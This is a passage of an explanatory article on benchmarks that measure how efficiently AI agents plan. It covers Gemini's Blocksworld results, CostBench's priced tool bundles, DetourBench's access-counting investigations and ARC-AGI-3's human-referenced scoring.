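Gemini found a cheapest plan for about a quarter of the 174 problems. Most of its failures were invalid plans, which it produced for 113 problems. When its plan was valid, it was a cheapest one 70% of the time. In the first three sets, 38 of its 43 valid plans (88%) were cheapest. The longest of its cheapest plans had 788 steps, far longer than any in PlanBench.

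Five of Gemini's 14 valid Harvest plans took more steps than necessary, although Bohnet and colleagues describe its plans as matching the minimum with "near-perfect precision". One plan took 668 steps where 666 would have been enough, but another took 456, 70% more than the minimum of 268. They also report a success rate of about 58% on both Harvest sets, but their counts of valid plans give 33% for the ordinary set and 36% for the interleaved one.

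#### Two targets in one tower

Gemini's plans were much less efficient when each tower held two targets. The optimal approach is to lift the upper target straight onto the new tower while clearing the way to the lower one. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that Gemini fell back on a less efficient way of clearing the towers. Its 13 valid but suboptimal plans cost between 20% and 46% more than the minimum.

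LAMA found as many cheapest plans as Gemini in this set and did better on some of the smaller problems. With eight towers, LAMA took the minimum of 84 steps and Gemini took 110. With ten, LAMA took the minimum of 106 and Gemini took 132. LAMA's plans then quickly got worse as the number of towers grew. With 20 towers, the minimum was 238 steps, Gemini took 302 and LAMA took 614. LAMA found no plans for larger problems, while Gemini solved eight of them, including two at the minimum cost.

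#### How hard the problems were

Bohnet and colleagues also tried A\* with the LM-Cut heuristic, a general-purpose method that guarantees a cheapest plan if it finishes. Within 60 seconds it solved only the smallest High Towers problem. However, the problems leave out the part of Blocksworld that makes finding a shortest plan NP-hard, so Gemini's results are less remarkable than this comparison suggests. In all four sets, a shortest plan moves each block at most once, so no block has to be put on the table temporarily before going to its final place. The problems therefore contain no deadlocks, and Gupta and Nau's short program would find a cheapest plan for every one.

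The planners that failed didn't have that program. They are built for any planning problem, and they had one minute to search an enormous number of possible arrangements. Gemini may have benefited from knowing how Blocksworld works, since the puzzle appears so often in published research. The results show that Gemini could follow long chains of facts accurately and ignore irrelevant blocks, but not whether it would choose well among overlapping deadlocks, where a planner has to compare different ways of saving moves.

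To test whether Gemini relied on familiarity with the puzzle, Bohnet and colleagues rewrote the problems as abstract networks of nodes and links, with no mention of blocks or towers. Gemini still found optimal plans for 14 of the 33 Grand Challenge problems, including one with 1,284 steps. It also failed on some easy ones, including the problem with a minimum of 22 steps, for which it returned a 22-step plan that didn't work. For an ordinary Harvest problem with a minimum of 1,614 steps, it gave an invalid plan of 16 steps. Evaluators therefore have to check that a plan works before comparing its length with the minimum, because an invalid plan can be as short as the minimum or shorter.

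The prompt may also have affected the results. It requested a correct plan without specifying that shorter plans were better, although the solved example was a cheapest plan. Gemini's summarised reasoning for one problem included a check that the plan was "optimized", so at least once it tried to keep the plan short without being told to. Running the same problems with an explicit request for the shortest plan would show whether the costly Harvest plans came from a lack of ability or a lack of instruction.

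#### How much the model reasoned

Gemini wrote about 47 tokens of reasoning for each step in the cheapest plan, and this ratio stayed roughly constant as the problems grew. The plan's cost includes only the moves, not this reasoning.

Bohnet and colleagues see the steady ratio as evidence that Gemini works through the problem one step at a time, tracing which blocks cover each target. Summaries of its reasoning fit this explanation because they list the covering blocks in order. But a model that chose a plan early and used most of its tokens to write it out and check it would also use a constant number of tokens per step. Failed attempts tended to use the most tokens, which suggests that Gemini lost track of long problems or ran out of room to reason, rather than giving up early to save effort.

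### Choosing among tools with different prices

A tool-calling agent often has to choose between tools that do similar jobs at different prices, whereas Blocksworld has only one kind of move, always at the same cost. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a small test of this choice. The test gives a model a task and a list of tools, and asks for a complete plan. The model never runs the tools, and is told to assume that they all work.

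For the cost test, Sun and colleagues selected 106 tasks that all five models in the comparison had solved. They used a language model to add prices and new tools, and checked the results by hand. Each original tool costs between 1 and 5 units. Three to six new "composite" tools each combine two or three steps of a known solution and cost less than the tools they replace. Two to four new "trap" tools look relevant but are overpriced, split a simple job into needless steps, or do something slightly different from what the task requires. No single tool can complete the whole task.

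One example task is to analyze a ritual in a series of film frames. Because of the prices, finding the cheapest plan can take some thought.

| Tool | What it does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Identifies the phases of the ritual | 3 |
| Original | Analyses emotions | 2 |
| Original | Identifies the setting | 3 |
| Original | Detects text | 2 |
| Original | Compares frames | 2 |
| Composite | Phases and emotions | 4 |
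| Composite | Phases, emotions and setting | 6 |
| Composite | Text detection and frame comparison | 3 |
| Trap | Extracts detailed data about a single frame | 8 |

If a plan needed all five original functions, calling the original tools separately would cost 12. A model could reduce this to 10 by combining phases with emotions for 4, identifying the setting for 3, and using the composite tool for text and frames for 3. The cheapest plan uses the two largest combinations, which cost 6 and 3, for a total of 9.

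The models were prompted to choose the path with the lowest total cost and were given no budget, so the task was cost-optimal planning. Another language model judged whether each plan would work. It compared each plan with a reference plan but was instructed to accept a cheaper one if its logic was sound.

| Model | Plans judged correct | Average cost, all tasks | Average cost, tasks all five models solved |
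|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.2% | 12.54 | 12.94 |
| GPT-5 | 89.5% | 13.21 | 13.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.5% | 13.70 | 13.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 14.40 | 14.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.5% | 15.40 | 16.15 |

The last column gives the fairest comparison because it covers the same solved tasks for every model. GPT-5 spent about 5% more than Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 25% more. Gemini 3 Pro also had the highest success rate, so as far as the judge could tell, its low cost didn't come from skipping necessary steps. Sun and colleagues conclude that the leading models show "preliminary economic rationality".

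That conclusion is hard to assess without knowing the lowest possible cost. An average of 12.94 could be close to it or well above it, and Sun and colleagues report neither a cost gap nor how often each model chose a trap tool. They also didn't run the same tasks without the instruction to save, so the differences may partly reflect how many steps each model normally includes in a plan. The number of tasks is also uncertain, because none of the success rates corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 106 tasks, while all of them are consistent with 57.

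The reference plans don't establish the minimum cost. Sun and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write them from earlier solutions, and say that each plan works but isn't guaranteed to be the best. The composite tools then make cheaper plans possible. To find the minimum, an evaluator would have to specify exactly which steps each tool can replace and have a program compare every valid combination. CostBench, the travel-planning test with priced tools, defines its tools precisely enough to calculate the cheapest sequence.

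## How does CostBench test for the cheapest sequence of tool calls?

In CostBench, an agent plans part of a trip through a fixed series of steps, which it can buy one at a time or in bundles. A bundle costs slightly more or slightly less than its steps bought separately, and the agent has to find the combination with the lowest total. In the basic version the prices never change, so a program can calculate the lowest total exactly.

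### Steps, tools and prices

The tasks cover six kinds of travel choice, such as a destination, a means of transport or a place to eat. Liu, Qian and colleagues, who built the test, had GPT-4o write each request in everyday language, so a traveller who wants luxury might say that money is no concern. The agent has to turn the request into a preference label, search for candidates, filter them and select one. A five-step task has two filtering steps, and an eight-step task has five.

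An "atomic" tool carries out one step, while a "composite" tool carries out two or more consecutive steps in a single call. For example, one composite tool chooses a preference label and then searches for places that match it. Every such sequence of steps has its own composite tool, except the sequence that covers the whole task, because a tool for it would let an agent finish in one call.

Each atomic tool has a random price between 15 and 25 units, with new prices for every request. A composite tool costs the sum of its parts plus a small random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 × √k, where k is the number of steps the tool combines. A two-step tool therefore usually costs within 0.3 units of its parts, which together cost about 40.

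The agent can't save money by skipping steps, because each tool accepts only certain types of data and returns another type. For instance, the search tool needs a preference label, which only a preference tool can produce. The agent keeps each piece of data it gets for the rest of the task, so it never needs to pay for the same step twice.

### How many routes there are

A route divides the steps into consecutive groups, with one tool call per group. In a task with steps A, B, C and D, an agent could call AB and then CD, or it could call A, then BC, then D. A task with N steps has N − 1 boundaries between neighbouring steps, and at each boundary the agent either starts a new call or continues the current one. This gives 2^(N−1) combinations. One of them has no breaks at all and would need the missing whole-task tool, so the number of routes is

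2^(N−1) − 1.

| Steps | Tools for the task | Routes | Expected cost of any route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 7 | 80 |
| 5 | 14 | 15 | 100 |
| 8 | 35 | 127 | 160 |

The last column is the same for every route of a given length because an atomic tool costs 20 units on average and the random amounts in the composite prices average zero. How an agent groups the steps therefore doesn't change the expected cost. For any particular request, though, one route is usually a little cheaper than the rest.

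### Finding the minimum

Liu, Qian and colleagues calculate the cheapest sequence of tool calls with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. A made-up three-step task shows how it works.

| Tool | Cost |
|---|---|
| A | 18.00 |
| B | 22.00 |
| C | 20.00 |
| AB | 39.85 |
| BC | 42.10 |

The algorithm records the lowest known cost of reaching each stage. Completing A costs 18. Completing A and B costs 40 with separate calls or 39.85 with the bundle, so the algorithm keeps 39.85. Adding C brings the total to 59.85. The alternative, A followed by BC, costs 60.10, so the reference minimum is 59.85. If two routes cost the same, the one with fewer calls counts as the cheapest, and the agent's prompt includes this rule.

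For comparison, the researchers simulated a "greedy" policy that always takes the tool with the lowest price per step. In this example it would start with A, because A costs 18 per step and AB costs about 19.93. It would then choose BC, at 21.05 per step, over B, at 22. This route is the most expensive of the three. The agent has to pay for every step anyway, so it should be looking for bundles that cost less than their parts, but the greedy policy only compares prices per step. It overspends by only 0.25 units, or about 0.4%.

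### Scoring one attempt

Liu, Qian and colleagues illustrate their measures with a task whose cheapest route uses two tools, costing 40.73 and 42.67, for a total of 83.40. The agent uses three other tools, costing 22.22, 38.55 and 23.56, for a total of 84.33.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Agent reached the goal | Yes |
| Exact match | No |
| Edit distance | 3 |
| Normalised edit distance | 1.0 |
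| Cost gap | 0.93 |
| Attainment | 0.989 |

The edit distance is the number of calls someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the agent's sequence into the cheapest one. Here that means replacing two calls and deleting the third. Dividing by the length of the longer sequence gives the normalised distance, which runs from 0 for identical sequences to 1 for sequences with nothing in common.

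The agent therefore gets the worst possible score on both exact match and normalised edit distance, even though it spent only 1.1% too much. CostBench doesn't report attainment, but 0.989 follows from the two totals.

### How ten models did

Liu, Qian and colleagues ran ten models on 381 requests with five steps each. They report the average cost gap over all runs that reached the goal, and a second average that leaves out runs with redundant tool calls.

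| Model | Exact match rate | Correct final answer | Average cost gap | Average cost gap without redundant calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.52% | 92.11% | 0.060 | 0.002 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.73% | 94.49% | 0.312 | 0.015 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.84% | 93.58% | 0.249 | 0.078 |
| GLM-4.5 | 54.33% | 90.55% | 0.165 | 0.066 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.60% | 90.55% | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.45% | 88.71% | 0.670 | 0.130 |
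| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 17.85% | 87.93% | 2.221 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.32% | 82.94% | 0.477 | 0.239 |
| GPT-4o | 13.65% | 90.29% | 1.179 | 0.228 |
| Greedy policy | 10.76% | n/a | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.71% | 63.25% | 0.303 | 0.303 |

GPT-4o gave the correct answer about 90% of the time but found the cheapest sequence of tool calls in fewer than one in seven cases. Scoring only the answers would rank it close to GPT-5.

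GPT-5's exact match rate is higher than its rate of correct answers, so in at least 3% of its runs it had the opposite problem and followed the cheapest route to a wrong answer. This can happen because the agent interprets the traveller's preferences in its first call. If it picks the wrong label, every later step costs the same as it would have with the right one.

The sample is large enough to support the main differences between models. The researchers estimate a margin of error of about 1 percentage point for GPT-5's exact match rate and 3 points on average across the models. They also retested two of the Qwen models with three other sets of random prices, and the results changed by less than 5%.

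Five of the models also took the test with eight steps, where the number of routes rises from 15 to 127.

| Model | Exact match rate | Average cost gap | Average cost gap without redundant calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.79% | 0.311 | 0.029 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.15% | 0.127 | 0.116 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.30% | 0.525 | 0.393 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.25% | 1.027 | 0.496 |
| Greedy policy | 3.41% | 0.524 | 0.524 |
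| Qwen3-14B | 1.57% | 0.503 | 0.475 |

The researchers describe the Qwen models' choices at this length as effectively random guesses. That is slightly too harsh, since picking one of the 127 routes at random would match the cheapest only 0.8% of the time.

All these results date from 2025. When Liu, Qian and colleagues presented the test at a conference in July 2026, GPT-5 was still the best model in their results, and their code page has no leaderboard for newer models. No CostBench results for models released in 2026 appear to be public. Current models probably do better, and the five-step version may now be too easy to separate the best of them. *Feasible is Not Enough* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied cost-optimal tool use on another benchmark, MultiSoTLBench, where its method raised task success by 46.21% and the optimality of solutions by 66.34%. Those gains come from different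 tasks, so they don't indicate how a new model would score on CostBench.

### Paying for the same step twice

Redundant calls account for most of the largest cost gaps. Liu, Qian and colleagues count a call as redundant if it repeats a step the agent has already completed or if the agent makes it after reaching the goal. In one of their examples, an agent pays for a preference label and then calls a composite tool that produces the label again before searching.

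A redundant call like this costs at least 15 units, while choosing the wrong grouping usually costs less than one. Gemini 2.5 Pro made only two redundant calls in the five-step test, but leaving out the affected runs lowers its average cost gap from 0.312 to 0.015. Those two calls therefore cost more than 100 units together, about as much as a whole task. DeepSeek-V3.1 made 16 redundant calls, and leaving out its affected runs lowers its average from 2.221 to 0.200.

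CostBench separates these runs because it treats redundant calls as a failure to keep track of progress rather than to reason about prices. This distinction helps developers fix the problem. But customers pay for redundant calls too, so the average over all runs is a better estimate of what an agent would waste in use.

CostBench doesn't charge for invalid calls or count them as part of the route, to separate an agent's skill at choosing tools from its skill at calling them. About 20% of GPT-4o's calls and 32.5% of Llama's were invalid, mostly because the agent tried to use a tool before it had the necessary data. CostBench also excludes runs that never reach the goal from its exact match rates, edit distances and cost gaps.

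### Do agents need to list every route?

The prompt tells the agent to list every possible route, add up the cost of each and choose the cheapest. It includes a worked example for a four-step task. To see whether agents did this, Liu, Qian and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o-mini, count the distinct routes in each agent's written plan. Agents that listed a larger share of the routes generally had higher exact match rates. The share fell as tasks got longer.

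This fits the idea that agents miss the cheapest route because they never consider it. However, GPT-4o-mini was told to count routes without judging whether they were valid, so an agent could raise its count with routes that don't work. A more capable model may also list more routes and add up prices more accurately, in which case listing more routes wouldn't be the cause of its success.

An agent can find the cheapest route without listing every one. All routes include the same steps, so only the cost of each composite tool compared with its parts matters. A five-step task has nine composite tools, and an eight-step task has 27. An agent could calculate the discount on each one, then work along the chain and keep the best total at each stage, as Dijkstra's algorithm does. For eight steps, this takes far less writing than adding up the cost of all 127 routes separately.

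When the researchers widened the price differences by increasing the random amounts in the composite prices, the models' exact match rates rose and their routes came closer to the cheapest ones. They argue that large differences let a model spot the cheapest route without calculating every total. Some of the errors in the main test are therefore failures to detect very small savings.

### How much a missed match costs

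At five steps, the greedy policy finds the cheapest route only 10.76% of the time, but it overspends by an average of 0.269 units on a task that costs about 100, for an attainment of about 0.997. An agent that ignored prices and chose one of the 15 routes at random would overspend by roughly 0.3 units on average, or about 0.3% of its spending, if it made no redundant calls.

Exact match rates therefore exaggerate the economic differences between these models. GPT-4o's rate is 82 points below GPT-5's, yet without redundant calls its average cost gap is 0.228 units, compared with 0.002 for GPT-5. This difference shows that GPT-5 compares prices far more carefully, but it is less than 0.25% of the total cost.

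The two measures can also rank agents differently. At eight steps, GPT-5 found the cheapest route more than twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its average cost gap was larger, at 0.311 units against 0.127, out of a total of about 160 units per task. Redundant calls account for the reversal. Without them, GPT-5's average gap is only 0.029, and it typically overspends by about 0.1 units when it misses the cheapest route. Gemini misses it more often and overspends by slightly more each time.

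While prices stay fixed in CostBench, no valid route can cost less than the reference, so requiring an exact match never penalises an agent for finding a better plan. The same requirement could do so in the test by Sun and colleagues, where an agent could beat the reference plan.

### Why the prices are so close

Liu, Qian and colleagues deliberately gave all the routes the same expected cost. If composite tools were always cheaper, an agent could score well by making as few calls as possible. Because the cost differences are random and centred on zero, the agent has to look at the actual prices. Random prices also prevent a model from memorising which tools are good value, and the invented tools keep it from relying on what it learned about real tools during training.

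These reasons would still apply if the differences were larger. If the random amounts had a standard deviation of 5 × √k instead of 0.1 × √k, they would still average zero and every route would still have the same expected cost, but an agent that chose at random would waste roughly 15 units per five-step task instead of 0.3. The code that Liu, Qian and colleagues released lets an evaluator change this setting, the price range and the number of steps. Larger differences would make the exact match rate more relevant to a buyer, but would probably also make the test easier.

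The researchers argue that the test is relevant in practice because agents often have to pay for search engines and other services and choose between tools that do the same job. They add that many tasks consist of steps in a fixed order. Their comparison of equivalent routes resembles a company's choice between buying services separately and buying them as a package. But packages tend to differ in price by more than a fraction of 1%, and may also differ in reliability or quality.

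The researchers also argue that conventional algorithms can't replace a language model here because users express their wishes vaguely. This is true of the first step, where the agent has to work out what the traveller wants. But the rest of the route doesn't depend on those preferences, as the researchers say when they discuss the mix of requests in the test. An agent that understood the request could pass the prices to a short program and get the cheapest route every time. CostBench therefore measures how well a model compares prices in its own reasoning, which may underestimate what the model could do if it could run code.

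### When something changes during the task

In a second version of the test, four kinds of change can occur in the environment while the agent is working. The last column of the table below gives the average normalised edit distance between the cheapest routes with and without the change.

| Change | What happens | Does the agent get a message? | Effect on the cheapest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned tool | A tool that the agent tries to call fails and becomes unavailable | Yes | 0.538 |
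| Changed prices | Every tool gets a new random price | No | 0.378 |
| Changed preferences | The traveller asks for something different | Yes | 0.295 |
| Removed tools | All composite tools of a certain length disappear | No | 0.214 |

When prices change or tools disappear, the agent can see the change in its list of tools, but only if it checks. The prompt instructs it to check at every step.

CostBench never removes atomic tools, and it limits the number of bans, so the agent can always finish. In a five-step task, for example, every route must begin with one of four tools, which cover the first one, two, three or four steps. Banning all four would leave the agent unable to start, so the limit is three.

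#### How the reference changes

After each change, the program updates the tools and prices and runs Dijkstra's algorithm again from the agent's current position. Suppose the cheapest route at the start is calls P, Q, R and S, and a change happens after Q. The cheapest way to finish is now T, U and V. If another change happens after U, the cheapest way to finish might become W and X. The reference sequence is then P, Q, T, U, W, X.

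Each part of this sequence is the cheapest plan if nothing else changes. An agent that expected a change and prepared for it could be marked wrong even if it spent less. Suppose it has two steps left, priced at 24 and 25, and a composite tool covers both for 48.90. If prices stay the same, the composite tool is the cheapest choice. But if all the prices are about to change, the agent would do better to pay 24 for the next step alone, because the last step will cost 20 on average after the change. Its expected total would be 44, almost 5 units less than the reference, but its sequence wouldn't match.

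The researchers don't compare total costs in this version for a similar reason. The reference treats each plan as final, so it isn't the cheapest sequence for someone who knew about the later changes in advance. An agent could make a poor choice, benefit from a lucky price change and spend less than the reference. They report only exact match rates and normalised edit distances, and only for runs in which the planned number of changes took place.

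#### How much worse the agents did

Price changes had the largest effect. One price change in a five-step task lowered GPT-5's exact match rate by around 20 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by almost 40. Bans lowered both rates by about 5 to 10 points. Changing preferences lowered the rate for every model tested, while removing tools had mixed effects, perhaps because it also left fewer routes to compare. In the hardest price-change setting, GPT-5 matched the reference 34.91% of the time, compared with 74.79% for eight-step tasks without changes.

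The agents coped better with bans than with new prices, even though bans change the cheapest route more. Liu, Qian and colleagues suggest that this is because a failed call comes with an error message, whereas an agent has to notice new prices for itself. That is plausible, but new prices also require more calculation, since the agent has to start again with new numbers for every tool instead of reusing the totals it has already worked out for the remaining routes, as it can after a ban. Repeating the test with a message that announces the new prices would show how much of the drop in performance comes from failing to notice them.

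The drop probably involves very little money. The new prices come from the same distribution as the old ones, so every way of completing the remaining steps still has the same expected cost. An agent that missed the change and kept to its original plan would typically spend only a few tenths of a unit more than necessary. In a real market, one supplier might double its price while another stayed the same, and an agent that missed this could lose much more.

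Several changes in one task lowered the rates further. In seven-step tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the cheapest route about 45% of the time without changes and only about 10% after three price changes. Qwen3-14B had no exact matches after two. The match rate can fall as changes accumulate even if agents plan equally well throughout, because an exact match requires the agent to choose correctly at the start and again after every change. An agent with a constant 70% chance of choosing correctly each time would achieve an exact match only 24% of the time after three changes. Reporting the match rate separately for each stretch between changes would show whether the agent's planning got worse.

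## What counts as the minimum when the agent must first find things out?

In the basic version of CostBench, an agent sees every tool and price before it starts, so it could match the computed minimum by planning well. An agent that has to investigate something usually can't, because it must pay to find out what a fully informed planner would already know. The gap between its cost and the minimum then includes both spending on poor choices and spending on discovery that no agent could have avoided.

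Say a document is in one of ten folders, nothing indicates which, and opening a folder costs 1 unit. The full-information minimum, the lowest cost for a planner that knows everything in advance, is 1. An agent that has to search does best by opening each folder at most once until it finds the document, which costs 5.5 units on average. Its average cost gap is 4.5 and its average attainment is about 0.29, even though it made no mistakes. A forgetful agent that reopens folders might average 8 units. Its gap would then be 7, with 4.5 due to the search itself and 2.5 due to reopening folders.

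To separate the two, an evaluator needs a third figure, the lowest average cost that any agent could achieve with the same starting information:

- discovery = lowest achievable average − full-information minimum
- waste = agent's average cost − lowest achievable average

This figure depends on how likely each possibility is. If the folder names rule out eight of the ten, it falls from 5.5 to 1.5, while the full-information minimum stays at 1. The probabilities are easy to state for ten identical folders but rarely easy for a hospital's records or an unfamiliar game. Two benchmarks avoid the calculation. *DetourBench* (2026) keeps the full-information minimum but uses tasks designed to limit the planner's unfair advantage. ARC-AGI-3 compares agents with people who also had to explore.

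### Shortest paths in robot navigation

Both benchmarks build on a measure from robot navigation. In *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018), Anderson, Chang and colleagues proposed "Success weighted by Path Length", or SPL, for robots that have to find their way to a target. Each attempt scores

S × l ÷ max(p, l),

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, l is the length of the shortest path and p is the length of the path the robot took. SPL is the average over all attempts. If the shortest path to a kitchen is 10 metres, a robot that travels 12.5 metres scores 0.8 and one that travels 40 metres scores 0.25. A robot that stops just outside the kitchen scores zero, as does one that never leaves the hall. In an unfamiliar building, the evaluator measures the robot against a path it had no way of knowing.

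An evaluator can also compare an agent's route with hand-checked routes. According to *DetourBench*, the 2025 benchmark CORE takes the longest acceptable route that is no longer than the agent's and divides its length by the length of the agent's route. The reference length therefore depends on how many steps the agent takes. If the acceptable routes have 6 and 10 steps, an agent that takes 9 steps scores 0.67, and an agent that takes 10 scores 1. A fixed minimum avoids this, but the evaluator has to prove that no shorter route exists.

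### How DetourBench finds the minimum

DetourBench gives an agent a case to investigate, such as a disputed prescription, a late freight shipment or a security flaw in a piece of software. The agent starts with a few records. Opening one may reveal links to others, or a credential that unlocks them. The agent can use a link at any time after finding it, without retracing its steps. Every access costs 1 unit, even if it is invalid or repeats an earlier one, while reasoning is free.

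The state of a task consists of the records the agent has opened, the credentials it holds, and whether the attempt is still active, has succeeded, or has ended in a wrong decision. A program starts from the initial state and lists every state the agent could reach with one access, then with two, and so on. Since every access counts equally, the first successful state it finds gives the minimum number of accesses. The search took less than a millisecond for the typical task and about a quarter of a second for the largest, which required 13,541 states. It would quickly become impractical for bigger tasks, since 30 records that an agent could open in any order give more than a billion combinations of opened records.

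The same search can start where a failed attempt stopped, to find how many more accesses the agent needed. For example, a task might list three similar policies, X, Y and Z. Only Y contains the password to an archive, which the agent must open before submitting its decision. The minimum is three accesses: Y, the archive and the submission.

| What the agent does | Accesses | Still needed | Attainment | Progress | Detour |
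|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens Y and the archive, then submits | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Opens X, Z, Y and the archive, then submits | 5 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Opens X and Y, then stops | 2 | 2 | None | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Opens X and Z, then stops | 2 | 3 | None | 0 | 0.67 |

Progress is the share of the minimum distance that the agent has covered. Detour is the number of accesses used plus the number still needed, minus the minimum, all divided by the minimum. The last two agents used the same number of accesses and both failed, but one was heading toward the goal. An agent that commits to a wrong decision gets neither figure, because it can't recover.

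In one freight task with a minimum of 20 accesses, six attempts failed in different ways but would all score zero under SPL. Two agents gave up one access short of the goal, although their detour figures imply they had used only 25 and 26 of the 30 accesses allowed. Three used up the budget when they were one to three accesses short. The sixth chose a wrong shipping plan, which ended the attempt.

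### Success and efficiency rank the models differently

The researchers ran five models three times on each of 25 tasks, for a total of 375 attempts.

| Model | Success rate | Average attainment of successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | 0.890 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.0% | 0.861 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.3% | 0.803 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 60.0% | 0.806 |
| GLM-5.2 | 58.7% | 0.836 |

GLM-5.2 had the lowest success rate but came third on attainment. It also came third on the 13 tasks that all five models solved at least once, with 0.851 against 0.829 for Qwen and 0.824 for DeepSeek. This second comparison is needed because each model's overall attainment covers only the tasks it solved, so GLM might have looked efficient by failing the tasks with the most room for waste.

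All the models succeeded in every attempt at eight of the tasks, so on those tasks they differ only in cost. They differed most on task 3, a software policy check with a minimum of 15 accesses.

| Model | Average accesses | Attainment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.0 | 0.882 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7 | 0.850 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 21.0 | 0.717 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.3 | 0.705 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.7 | 0.693 |

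Claude and GLM both completed this task without any repeated or invalid accesses. GLM's 6.7 extra accesses were to valid records it didn't need, such as those for unrelated software packages. Counting redundant calls, as CostBench does, would therefore miss the whole difference between the most and least efficient models on the task.

### A tight budget hides the slowest attempts

The agents could use at most 1.5 times the minimum number of accesses, rounded up. In task 3 the minimum was 15 and the limit was 23, so a successful agent couldn't have an attainment below 15 ÷ 23, or about 0.65. Across the benchmark, the lowest attainment possible for a successful agent is close to two thirds, which helps explain why all the averages are above 0.8.

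Suppose an agent needs 1.2 times the minimum in half of its attempts and 1.6 times in the other half. With this budget, its success rate is 50% and its attainment is 0.83. With no limit, its success rate would be 100% and its attainment would be 0.73. Attainment is higher under the budget because the less efficient attempts fail and are left out of the average.

This probably happened often. Of the 99 failed attempts, 95 exhausted the budget, and about half of those were within two accesses of the goal. Repeated and invalid accesses accounted for only 7.6% of the budget used in failed attempts, so the agents mostly used their budgets on new records. GLM's low success rate may therefore partly reflect slow searching rather than an inability to solve the tasks. Rerunning the benchmark with a limit of two or three times the minimum would show how much, but the researchers didn't vary the limit.

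### Removing one sentence

A separate experiment tested how much a small piece of information matters. The researchers built 40 problems in which an agent has to find the legal provisions that apply. The agent can use a "point-in-time view", which shows the provisions as they stood on a given date. In one version of each problem, a sentence in the starting material mentions this view. In the other, the researchers deleted the sentence but kept the link to the view. Four models each tried both versions of every problem three times, making 960 attempts in total.

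| Model | Opened the view, with and without the sentence | Success rate, with and without the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 100%, 5% | 98%, 42% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96%, 68% | 69%, 38% |
| GLM-5.2 | 87%, 32% | 71%, 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77%, 2% | 85%, 42% |

On average, deleting the sentence lowered the success rate by 41 percentage points, and the agents read about three more irrelevant provisions per attempt. Even when the same model solved the same problem with and without the sentence, average attainment fell from 0.763 with it to 0.637 without it.

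The full-information minimum is the same in both versions, because a planner that knows everything doesn't need the sentence. Without it, the models planned no worse, but their attainment dropped. A thorough agent could have avoided some of this loss by noticing the link and trying it. DeepSeek did so in 68% of its attempts but succeeded in only 38%, so finding the view wasn't enough to solve the problem.

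### Why a lucky guess doesn't count

A planner that knows everything has another advantage when the goal is to give an answer. If the question is whether a refund is due and the answer is yes, the planner can submit "yes" without reading anything. The minimum would then be one action, and every agent that checked the evidence would appear to have taken unnecessary actions. An agent that guessed would be right half the time, and each correct guess would receive a perfect attainment of 1.

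DetourBench prevents this by making the evidence a prerequisite. In the freight task, for instance, the agent can't start its final review until it has opened ten specified records, so even the all-knowing planner has to open them. The agent then chooses among three shipping plans, and it can't try each in turn because a wrong choice ends the attempt. The prerequisites guarantee that the agent has seen the evidence but not that it has used it, since an agent that understood none of the records could still guess the right plan one time in three.

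The researchers checked whether the steps on the cheapest routes were necessary by removing them one at a time and repeating the search. In 309 of 314 cases the goal became unreachable, and in the other five the planner found a substitute. An unreachable goal shows that the task requires the step, but the content of a record could still be irrelevant to the decision. For four tasks, the researchers therefore also changed the facts. In a customs case, moving the date of an import from April to June 1993 raised the correct duty from 5.3% to 20%, as it should have. They did not change the facts in the other 21 tasks, which rely on the scenario as written.

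The planner's one remaining advantage is that it always opens the right record first when several look alike. In a task with a minimum of 12 accesses, even a perfect agent that twice had to choose among three indistinguishable records would make two extra accesses on average, for an attainment of about 0.86. Claude's average of 0.890 might therefore be close to the best possible or leave plenty of room for improvement. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate reasonable searching from waste without a reference agent that has the same information as the models.

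They also chose the 20 main tasks after seeing how models behaved, keeping those that separated the models by success or cost. So the eight tasks that every model solved at different costs show that such differences exist, but not that they are common. With only three attempts per model on each task, small differences between models mean little.

### People as the reference

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. It gets no instructions or stated goal, so it has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

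The reference comes from people who have never seen the game before. In the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the researchers describe testing each game on ten members of the public, who had one attempt at it. Because these people also had to explore, their action counts already include some cost of discovery. The researchers compare three figures for each level:

- the optimal playthrough, an estimate of the fewest actions for someone who already understands the game;
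- the best first attempt, the fewest actions any participant used on that level;
- the human baseline, a typical first attempt, which the official score uses.

They interpret the difference in moves between the optimal playthrough and the best first attempt as the number needed for discovery. This is only a rough estimate, since the best of ten first attempts may have been partly lucky and may also include a few badly planned moves.

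As in DetourBench, the designers tried to prevent successes by chance. They required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, except in the opening levels, which introduce the controls and are meant to be easy. Random play solves one of these opening levels once in 355 tries.

### How the score works

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the current rules. For each level, the evaluators rank the people who completed it by their number of actions and take the one in the middle. With an even number of people, they take the slower of the middle two, so the baseline is the third-best result whether four or five people finished. The level score is then

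(human baseline ÷ agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

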